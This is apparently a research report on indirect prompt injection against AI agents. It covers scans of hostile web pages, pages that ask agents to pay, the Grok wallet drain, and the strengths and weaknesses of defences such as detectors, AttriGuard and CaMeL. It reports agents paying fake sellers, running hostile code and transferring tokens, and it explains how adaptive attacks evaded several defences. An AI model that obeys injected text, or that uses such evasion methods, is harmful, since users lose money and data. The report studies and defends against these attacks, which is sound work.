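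They then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 injections. The table groups the injections by purpose, and an injection can count in more than one row.

| Purpose of the text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
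| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 injections meant to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted secrets. Khodayari and colleagues list no category for payment requests. They derived their categories from the texts they found, so a large group of payment requests would probably have had its own. A few could still be among the 2,632 injections with no clear purpose.

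Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments, forum posts and similar user contributions. Hostile reviews like those in StakeBench are therefore rare in this data.

Older copies of the same pages suggest slower growth than Google's figure. Of about 9,680 pages with an injection in October 2025, at least 8,600 already had one three months earlier, so the total grew by at most about 13% in that time. Google's figure covers a later period and only malicious cases, so both could be right if malicious injections are growing faster than the rest.

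Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, giving the models each page in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model recognised the injection. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed it in 5 of 800 runs. Across all models, the rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The rate was lower for a page's full code, but some of that code was too long for the smaller models to process.

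These rates come from mostly crude text and a task with no tools to misuse, so they don't show how often an agent with a payment card would obey a page written to make it pay.

### What a search for known phrases misses

Both scans leave out most social media and everything behind a login, including email. They also miss any site that shows hostile text only to AI agents, as Ayush Paul's imitation coffee shop did. Khodayari and colleagues say their search could also miss injections that are disguised, placed in images, or written in languages other than English, and they call their count a lower bound.

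The larger gap is that both searches began with phrases typical of injections, so neither could have found a false claim that contained no instruction. In the tests of AP2, one such claim, that a shop had discontinued a cheaper product, misled most models. The scans are therefore good evidence that crude attempts at theft are rare, but they provide almost no evidence about false sales claims written to steer agents.

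### Pages that ask for money

Security companies have found pages with injections that do request payments. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, uses the company's own monitoring data and gives percentages but no totals. The most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, only 157 of the 15,387 injections, or 1%, contained destructive or similar commands. The definitions differ, and Unit 42's data probably over-represents malicious sites because the company monitors the web for threats.

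Unit 42 describes 12 cases, including four in which attackers sought payments. Separately, it describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it, hidden using different methods. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked on a real reviewing system.

A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint had found by searching for four phrases. Two of the pages were meant to obtain payments. Another included a request for an API key, a password that programs use. That page may have been an exercise, because it also included instructions for AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden target in a hacking competition.

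Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the report documents only the pages, not any agent acting on them. Sewani also takes wording shared between sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. Repetition can also come from people copying a well-known phrase. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

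The third company report, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, followed in July 2026. The reports overlap, and together they describe six different payment requests:

| What the page wanted the agent to pay for | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer to the attacker's PayPal account | $5,000 | Unit 42 and Sewani |
| "Prototype" running shoes | $45 | Unit 42; Zscaler lists the same site |
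| A software licence | $3 | Zscaler |
| A "pro plan" for a language model service | Not given | Unit 42 |
| A donation, on a site with 3D models | Not given | Unit 42 |
| A donation, on another site | Not given | Sewani |

The shoe and licence pages belong to one group of sites, so at most five separate operators wrote these requests. Some of the requests are also more dishonest than others. The subscription request was part of the plan's own description, so it is closer to pushy selling than to an anonymous demand for $5,000.

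All three companies sell protection against such pages and advertise it in their reports, so they have a reason to choose alarming examples and strong words. Unit 42, for example, writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique. The pages are still good evidence, because each report lists them and others can check them. Google, which judged the attacks unsophisticated, also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI assistants that read the web.

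### A three-dollar licence

Zscaler's main example is a site posing as the documentation for a Python package. Its author filled the page with keywords so it would rank highly when developers or their agents searched for help installing the package. An average of one page in 124,000 understates this danger, because the agents most likely to pay are those that find the site through search.

The page tells the agent that an error will go away once it buys a $3 developer licence. The claim appears both in text placed outside the visible area and in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary intended for search engines. The agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. If it pays in ether, the page displays a fake licence key, so the purchase seems to have worked.

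The site disguises the payment as a step in the user's task, like the false discount in F-Secure's test. It shows its payment options to human visitors too, so its author evidently hoped to cheat people as well as agents. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website.

To see whether the page worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it in an isolated environment with no real money. Of the 26 models it tried, four (15%) paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports one verdict per model and no success rates, so a model that didn't pay might pay on another attempt. The share of agents in use that would pay could also differ from 15%, because people use some of these models far more than others.

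Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure. A limit might not have helped much, since few people would set one below $3. A list of allowed sellers would have been more useful. In the AP2 tests, such a list blocked every redirected payment.

A second site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told AI systems to treat it as the official address and rank it first. This site asked for no payment, so Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the 26 models which addresses they trusted. The answer depended on what else they saw:

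- With the real DeBank site for comparison, no model trusted the fake one.
- With other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 trusted it.
- With nothing but the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it.

Zscaler reports in its summary that 2 of the 26 models failed, but that total combines one failure from each of two tests. A trustworthy source protected every model, which is the more useful finding.

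### Has anybody lost money?

The OECD's AI incident monitor covers Zscaler's findings in an entry titled *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*. The entry reports that the two campaigns caused unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses", and classes the harm as "realized, not just potential". The page labels both statements as AI-generated and carries a disclaimer that they are not the OECD's official views.

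Zscaler's report doesn't support them. The only agents it identifies as having paid were Zscaler's own, in the isolated test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a news article with the same title as Zscaler's report, describes the sites more accurately, as having tried to manipulate agents into paying. The OECD's model may have mistaken the test results for reports of real victims.

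The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet doesn't show whether anyone paid through the page. It had received payments, but they were larger than the page's price, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in the wallet.

The closest case to a confirmed loss happened on social media. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had automatically created a wallet for xAI's chatbot Grok, and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that enabled it to make transfers. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker then sent a message in Morse code through X. In response, Grok and Bankr's bot transferred 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

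The OECD's entry on this case is also machine-written, but independent sources support it. The AI Incident Database lists the incident under 4 May 2026, and Bankr's founder said about 80% of the money had been returned. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the recovery depended on people cooperating after the transfer, not on limits set before it.

This shows that injected text can move real money, but the attacker sent the message directly to the bots rather than planting it on a web page for a shopper's agent to read. No user had asked the bots to do anything. According to Bankr's founder, the wallet had no administrator at xAI.

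None of these reports identifies a person whose agent lost money or data to a hostile web page, and none counts injections on the web after February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues revised their study in November, but its data is from October 2025.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an email campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The attackers posed as executives of the target company and sent invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. Each email also contained invisible text for any AI agent that handled the inbox. Scans of web pages would not find this text because it was sent by email. Invoice fraud already works on people, and adding a few hidden lines takes little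 extra effort, so attackers have reason to do it even if few recipients use an agent.

### Why a lack of victims proves little

A victim has to notice the loss and then trace it to a web page, and both are difficult. A $3 charge for a developer licence looks normal on the statement of somebody whose agent writes software. The agent may report that it fixed the error, and it did receive a licence key for the payment. The bank sees a payment made with the customer's own card. If the agent leaked data instead, the user may see no sign of it.

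The page may also have changed or disappeared before anyone checks it. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the main content were gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. Poisoned components leave more evidence. Registries keep a record of each release, as npm did for postmark-mcp, and researchers can examine malicious skills directly.

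The Grok case became public under the opposite conditions. The message was on a social network, the transfer was on a public blockchain, the sum was large and the account was famous.

How much we can infer from the lack of public cases depends on how likely each victim is to become publicly known. If each victim independently had a 1% chance, the probability of no public case would be about 5% with 300 victims (0.99³⁰⁰) and about 61% with 50. On that assumption, the lack of public cases is fairly strong evidence against thousands of victims but hardly any evidence against a few dozen. The 1% is a guess, and for a $3 charge the true figure could be much lower.

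There are better reasons to think victims are few. The hostile pages are rare and mostly crude, 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test didn't pay, and few shoppers have an agent that can complete a purchase. All three could change quickly, and more shoppers will have such an agent if shopping agents succeed.

Unit 42 published the Stripe and PayPal links used by three of the four payment pages it reported. Those two companies can see whether anyone paid through the links, so they could find out more than any scan of the web.

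## Can models learn to ignore injected instructions?

Most models already ignore crude injections, as 22 of the 26 did on Zscaler's page selling a fake licence. To resist more careful attackers, developers have changed how untrusted text reaches the model, trained the model further, and added separate programs that look for attacks.

### Marking text and repeating the request

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These two resemble the delimiters and prompt repetition that Alizadeh and colleagues tried in their simulated bank.

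Both defences are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task, but an attacker can instead present the malicious action as a step the task requires. Reminding the model of the task doesn't expose that lie. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences on AgentDojo, the simulated environment with an office, a bank and other settings. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that the researchers adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

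To help, markers must also affect the model's behaviour. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the model's internal activations depended much more on the style of a passage than on its tags.

### Training on ranks and on attacks

Training can make a model give more weight to the markers that identify where text came from. In one approach, developers train the model on conversations in which two sources conflict, such as a system instruction and a tool result, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. But the ranking doesn't help if the model mistakes a tool result for a message from someone with authority.

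Another approach is to train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ splits the input into an instruction part and a data part, puts hostile instructions in the data part of many training examples, and trains the model to answer as if those instructions weren't there. SecAlign pairs each attacked example with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker, and trains the model to prefer the first.

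MetaSecAlign, a later version meant for agents, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%. They also defeated StruQ in every case they tried, although the attacker's goal in those tests was only to make the model print a particular phrase. Most of the successful attacks on trained models imitated system-level instructions, so training had not stopped the models from mistaking an attacker's text for the system's.

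Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers. Training those systems on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect them against new ones. Training helped only when researchers kept generating new attacks as the system learned, and only against the kinds they had generated. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that a language model can learn to recognise a commanding tone or a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, but an attacker can then write something that resembles an office procedure.

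### Detectors

Detectors are usually small language models, trained on examples of harmless and hostile text, that check the input or output of the agent's model. Nasr and colleagues got past three such detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

Many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful. An instruction to copy invoices to an outside accountant could be legitimate in one office and theft in another, and a detector can't distinguish the two from the text alone. A detector strict enough to stop such texts will also block many legitimate ones.

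Some detectors test what the text does to a model instead of how it reads. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails, the text has presumably taken control of it. Nasr and colleagues evaded DataSentinel by redefining the model's task instead of replacing it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, they probably came from the outside text. Attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked and could write text that took effect only in the first run.

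AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own defence, reverses MELON's test by keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. Before each tool call, it repeats the decision with a version of the outside text rewritten to keep the facts but lose the power to command. It blocks the call if the agent no longer wants to make it. Two details make this workable:

- The second run starts from the same history as the first, because an agent starting afresh might take a different route for innocent reasons.
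- AttriGuard compares the purpose of the calls and not their exact wording, which varies from run to run.

The check roughly doubles the amount of text the model processes and reduces utility by about 3%. It stopped all the standard attacks. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on the standard attacks. AttriGuard's developers ran the attacks, so the 6.6% is best treated as a minimum until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

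He and colleagues do not aim to address two kinds of attack. The first changes only what the agent writes, such as its review of a research paper, and does not make it use a tool. In the second, the user has let text that the attacker can edit decide what the agent does. For example, if a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and the agent obeys the user by doing it. People often want agents to follow instructions in documents, so a model that ignored all such instructions would be less useful. A false claim about a product is a different problem because it contains no instruction to ignore.

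### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Several of these defences looked almost perfect when their developers tested them, mostly against a fixed list of attacks. Often other researchers had published the list for use against older models, and some developers had also used examples from such lists to build the defence. A real attacker, however, can change an attack after seeing it fail.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences, some of them against jailbreaks. Each attack repeated a loop of proposing hostile texts, scoring how well each worked against the defended system, and using the best ones to produce the next set. Software ran the loop in some tests, and people ran it in others through an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most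 likely to succeed. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated search broke 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the contestants together broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken by the contestants if at least one of them broke it.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger sending an email has neither advantage, but can buy the same commercial assistant as the victim and practise on it. Fixed tests are therefore a fair guide to how well a defence will stop careless attackers, but a poor one when attackers are determined.

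Many attackers are careless, though. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, so a detector that recognised those templates would stop nearly all of those injections. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against careless attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

### What the laboratories report

Apart from AttriGuard, those defences date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models resist injections much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which gives results on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Their success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the most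 resistant model from another company, and ranged from 20.0% (Sol) to 43.9% (Luna) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

Anthropic chose which results to publish, but it did not design this benchmark alone or in secret. Gray Swan works with several laboratories. The paper on its large public injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes.

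Opus 5.5 followed in September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test included, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the new model as more resistant. Anthropic tested its behaviour as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use without the extra safeguards customers get, so the product may be safer than the model alone. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

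Resistance depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports two results for Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Agents that shop through a browser are much closer to the second case.

Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each of its browser environments and measured the share of attacks that succeeded:

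| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |

With the improved safeguards, the smaller models did better than Opus 4.5 did without them. Each figure covers about 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, so even a 1.4% success rate means roughly 31 to 45 attacks succeeded.

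The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

OpenAI's published results are less detailed about the same risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attacker types into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrives through tools or outside content, such as an email or a web page.

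The laboratories' own documents are hard to compare because each laboratory tests different things. VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on outside benchmarks and its own browser environments, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connected services. Google divided its safety information between a model card and a separate report, and Meta released open weights and security tools but no card for a closed model.

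### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is nearly certain to in 1,000. Under these assumptions, even a very low success rate offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

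The formula can be checked against several published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 results, which come from a Gray Swan benchmark, as do the first two results in the table. The last row is the test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
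|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The measured success rate is lower in every case than independent attempts would produce, and the gap is large after many attempts. On Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have reached 79%, but the attackers needed 200.

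The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. If every scenario has the same 1% risk, 100 attempts succeed at least once in about 63% of scenarios. But if attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real models are somewhere in between. The chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a convex function of p, so its average over scenarios is at least as large as its value at the average p. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate when the risk varies between scenarios but stays constant within each one.

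An attacker can exceed that limit by learning from failed attempts. In Louck and colleagues' attacks on a payment agent, three rounds of rewording raised one success rate from 32% to 90%. Safeguards can slow a persistent attacker without stopping them. Even with safeguards, attackers given 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.1% of the time.

An attacker can also target many victims once each. The expected number of successes is the number of victims multiplied by p, whether or not the attempts are independent. A message with a 0.2% success rate sent to 100,000 agents would work on 200 of them on average. But if all the agents used the same model and received the same text, the actual number could be far from the average, because a text that fools one would probably fool many.

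### An outside test with harder tasks

PromptArmor, the company that showed how Copilot Cowork could leak files, published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark for newer models, in November 2026. It adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company's researchers based the attacks on ones they had found in the real world, with goals that include stealing data and installing ransomware. Every model ran at medium effort, with five attempts per case. The table shows nine of the 22 models.

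| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

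Neighbouring models at the top differ too little to rank. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is large, and so is xAI's improvement from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. But newer models aren't always safer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a rate of 31.4%, well below its successor K3.1 Pro's, and Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5.

Opus 5's 10.0% rate is five times its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, even though the attacker had three times as many attempts there. PromptArmor says existing benchmarks use simplified tasks and outdated attacks that no longer work on the best models. The gap fits that explanation but can't confirm it, because the two tests differ in too many ways. To separate the causes, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes this method, drawing on a study of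 14 models.

PromptArmor sells services for managing AI risk, so high attack success rates are good for its business. It advertises that it has the highest rates on every provider's leading models. Anthropic, in contrast, benefits from low rates when it publishes results for its own products. Despite these opposing incentives, both companies' results show that the best current models resist most attacks, but none resists all of them.

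### Is training making the problem manageable?

In a post quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found this more exciting than any of the model's other scores. In a longer version of the quotation, in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he adds that the success rate of injections falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes for injections and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

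Two months later, Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and in up to 80% of his tries it ran hostile code. This shows that a single well-made attack can have a much higher success rate than a laboratory's average. It doesn't refute Cherny, because Rehberger may not have faced the same combination of defences and was demonstrating one attack chosen because it worked.

OpenAI has been less hopeful, acknowledging in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In March 2026 it compared the problem to social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates an employee. Companies don't expect training to make every employee immune to fraud, so they also limit what one deceived employee can do. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, sophisticated attempts succeeded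 about half the time before they triggered countermeasures.

Security expert Bruce Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied under the post that the proof Schneier relies on concerns jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, and the evidence from current models supports the weaker claim that nobody has yet built a general-purpose agent that resists every injection.

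The improvement is valuable for an ordinary user. Suppose an agent reads 100 web pages a day, and one page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in Khodayari and colleagues' search. The agent would encounter about 0.3 injections a year. At a rate of 0.2%, it would obey one about every 1,700 years, compared with about every 110 years at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%. Most of those injections would be pranks. The estimate is rough, because an agent that searches for software or bargains may encounter hostile pages more often than average.

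The calculation doesn't apply to someone an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can send as many emails as they like, rehearse on the same model, and choose the kind of attack that works best. Even if only 2% of attempts succeed, the attacker has reason to keep trying. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, and a spending limit can cap its size, but nobody can make a medical history private again once a stranger has read it.

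## Can limits around the model contain a successful injection?

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, so many researchers assume the model will sometimes be deceived and try to restrict what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations such as IBM, Google and ETH Zurich who recommend this approach. Their principle, which Willison quotes elsewhere, is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able "to trigger any consequential actions". Developers who follow this principle deliberately give up some of the agent's abilities.

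*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits around the model by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, as if an injection had already succeeded, so the outcome depended mainly on the surrounding software. The limits reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points.

### Why taking away tools is not enough

A tool filter limits an agent to the tools its task requires. It can't stop a bill-paying agent from paying a thief, because the agent needs the payment tool to pay bills. This is what He and colleagues call a data-flow attack, in which the attacker changes an argument, such as the account number, in a call the agent was going to make anyway.

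Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's simulated bank, the attack needs tool calls that the user's task does not. In the other 47, about a third, the calls for the user's task could be enough to carry out the attack.

A limit therefore has to examine a tool call's arguments as well as the tool. The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) does this by checking, for example, whether a recipient appears in the user's request or in a directory. In a replay of AgentDojo's correct tool calls, the gateway allowed everything needed for 91 of the 97 user tasks. It also blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that could be replayed. It blocked 143 of 144 attacks in the banking tasks but only 79 of 120 in the travel tasks, where some attackers wanted the agent to write a hotel review or add a calendar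 event. Those actions send nothing to a suspicious address, so the gateway allowed them.

Five of the six tasks the gateway wrongly blocked involved inviting someone whose email address was on a web page. An attacker can also put an address on a web page, so the gateway can't allow these legitimate invitations without more information about the page.

### How CaMeL pays a bill

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where every argument came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

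1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the planning model can't see it.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and returns the account number and amount. A hostile email may deceive this model, but the only effect is to change the values it returns.
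4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from a labelled value inherits the label.
5. Before the payment, a rule written in code examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. If the account is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

The separation also helps privacy. The company that runs the planning model sees only the user's request, and the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

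The labels matter as much as the separation. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models, but without labels an attacker could still get the reading model to return the wrong account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example in which the reading model copies private notes into an email reply that the program was always going to send. A computer-checked proof shows that with labels and a suitable rule, the reply never reaches the attacker, whatever the reading model does.

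### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new branch.

The rules determine what can happen within those steps. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a strict rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. A looser rule might check only that the recipient is one of the user's saved payees. The table applies both rules to an $80 electricity bill from a saved payee.

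| What the email contains | Rule on the recipient only | Rule on the recipient and amount |
|---|---|---|
| The honest bill | Paid | Refused, or the user must approve |
| The bill and an instruction to forward the inbox | Bill paid, nothing forwarded | Nothing forwarded; payment refused, or the user must approve |
| The attacker's account number | Refused, or the user must approve | Refused, or the user must approve |
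| The right payee but a false amount of $800 | Paid | Refused, or the user must approve |

Both amounts come from the same email, so neither rule can distinguish the genuine one from the false one. The looser rule allows the false bill to be paid, and the strict rule blocks the genuine one. CaMeL's designers treat a payment dictated by the document as outside the system's scope. Garby and colleagues found that similar systems fail in similar cases, and they regard this as a limit of tracking where data came from.

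They also found flaws in CaMeL's software. If a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, for example, then leaving it unchanged reveals that the balance is high. The interpreter can miss this leak because it doesn't label a value in a branch that never runs. Refusals can leak information too. CaMeL retries after a failure, and whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, so enough attempts could reveal all of it. The proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* suggest hiding a refused call's arguments, since an attacker who sees them can learn the secret. Seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

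### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL blocks many legitimate tasks as well as attacks. In the reruns below, the percentages are user tasks completed without an attack.

| Study | Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adding CaMeL | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Adding CaMeL | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Garby and colleagues, bank only | GPT-5.2 | Turning on CaMeL's rules | 66.7% | 37.5% |
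| Garby and colleagues, bank only | MiMo-v2.5 | Turning on CaMeL's rules | 70.8% | 37.5% |

Both models completed about half as many banking tasks with the rules on as with them off, though the percentages have wide margins of error because there are only 16 tasks. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, which the rules forbid.

Planning without seeing the data can itself keep agents from completing tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of cooperating agents on industrial maintenance tasks with the rules turned off, and CaMeL still reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may recover some of it. Usually, the agents failed because they could tell that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its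 result, when the plan was already fixed.

CaMeL was also slow in He and colleagues' test, taking 165 seconds per task with Gemini, compared with 11 seconds for an undefended agent.

In return, it stopped every attack in several of these tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The study's own design, which lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, completed 59, but a small share of attacks on it succeeded.

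### Attempts to recover the lost tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate when CaMeL's rules were on. Randori's planning model can specify in advance that a particular step may use a value from an untrusted source, such as the account number in a bill the user has asked it to pay. The comparison somewhat favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's rules.

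Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With the advance declarations turned off, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks. Much of the usefulness that the declarations restore therefore comes from trusting the documents that users ask agents to act on, which a forged bill can exploit.

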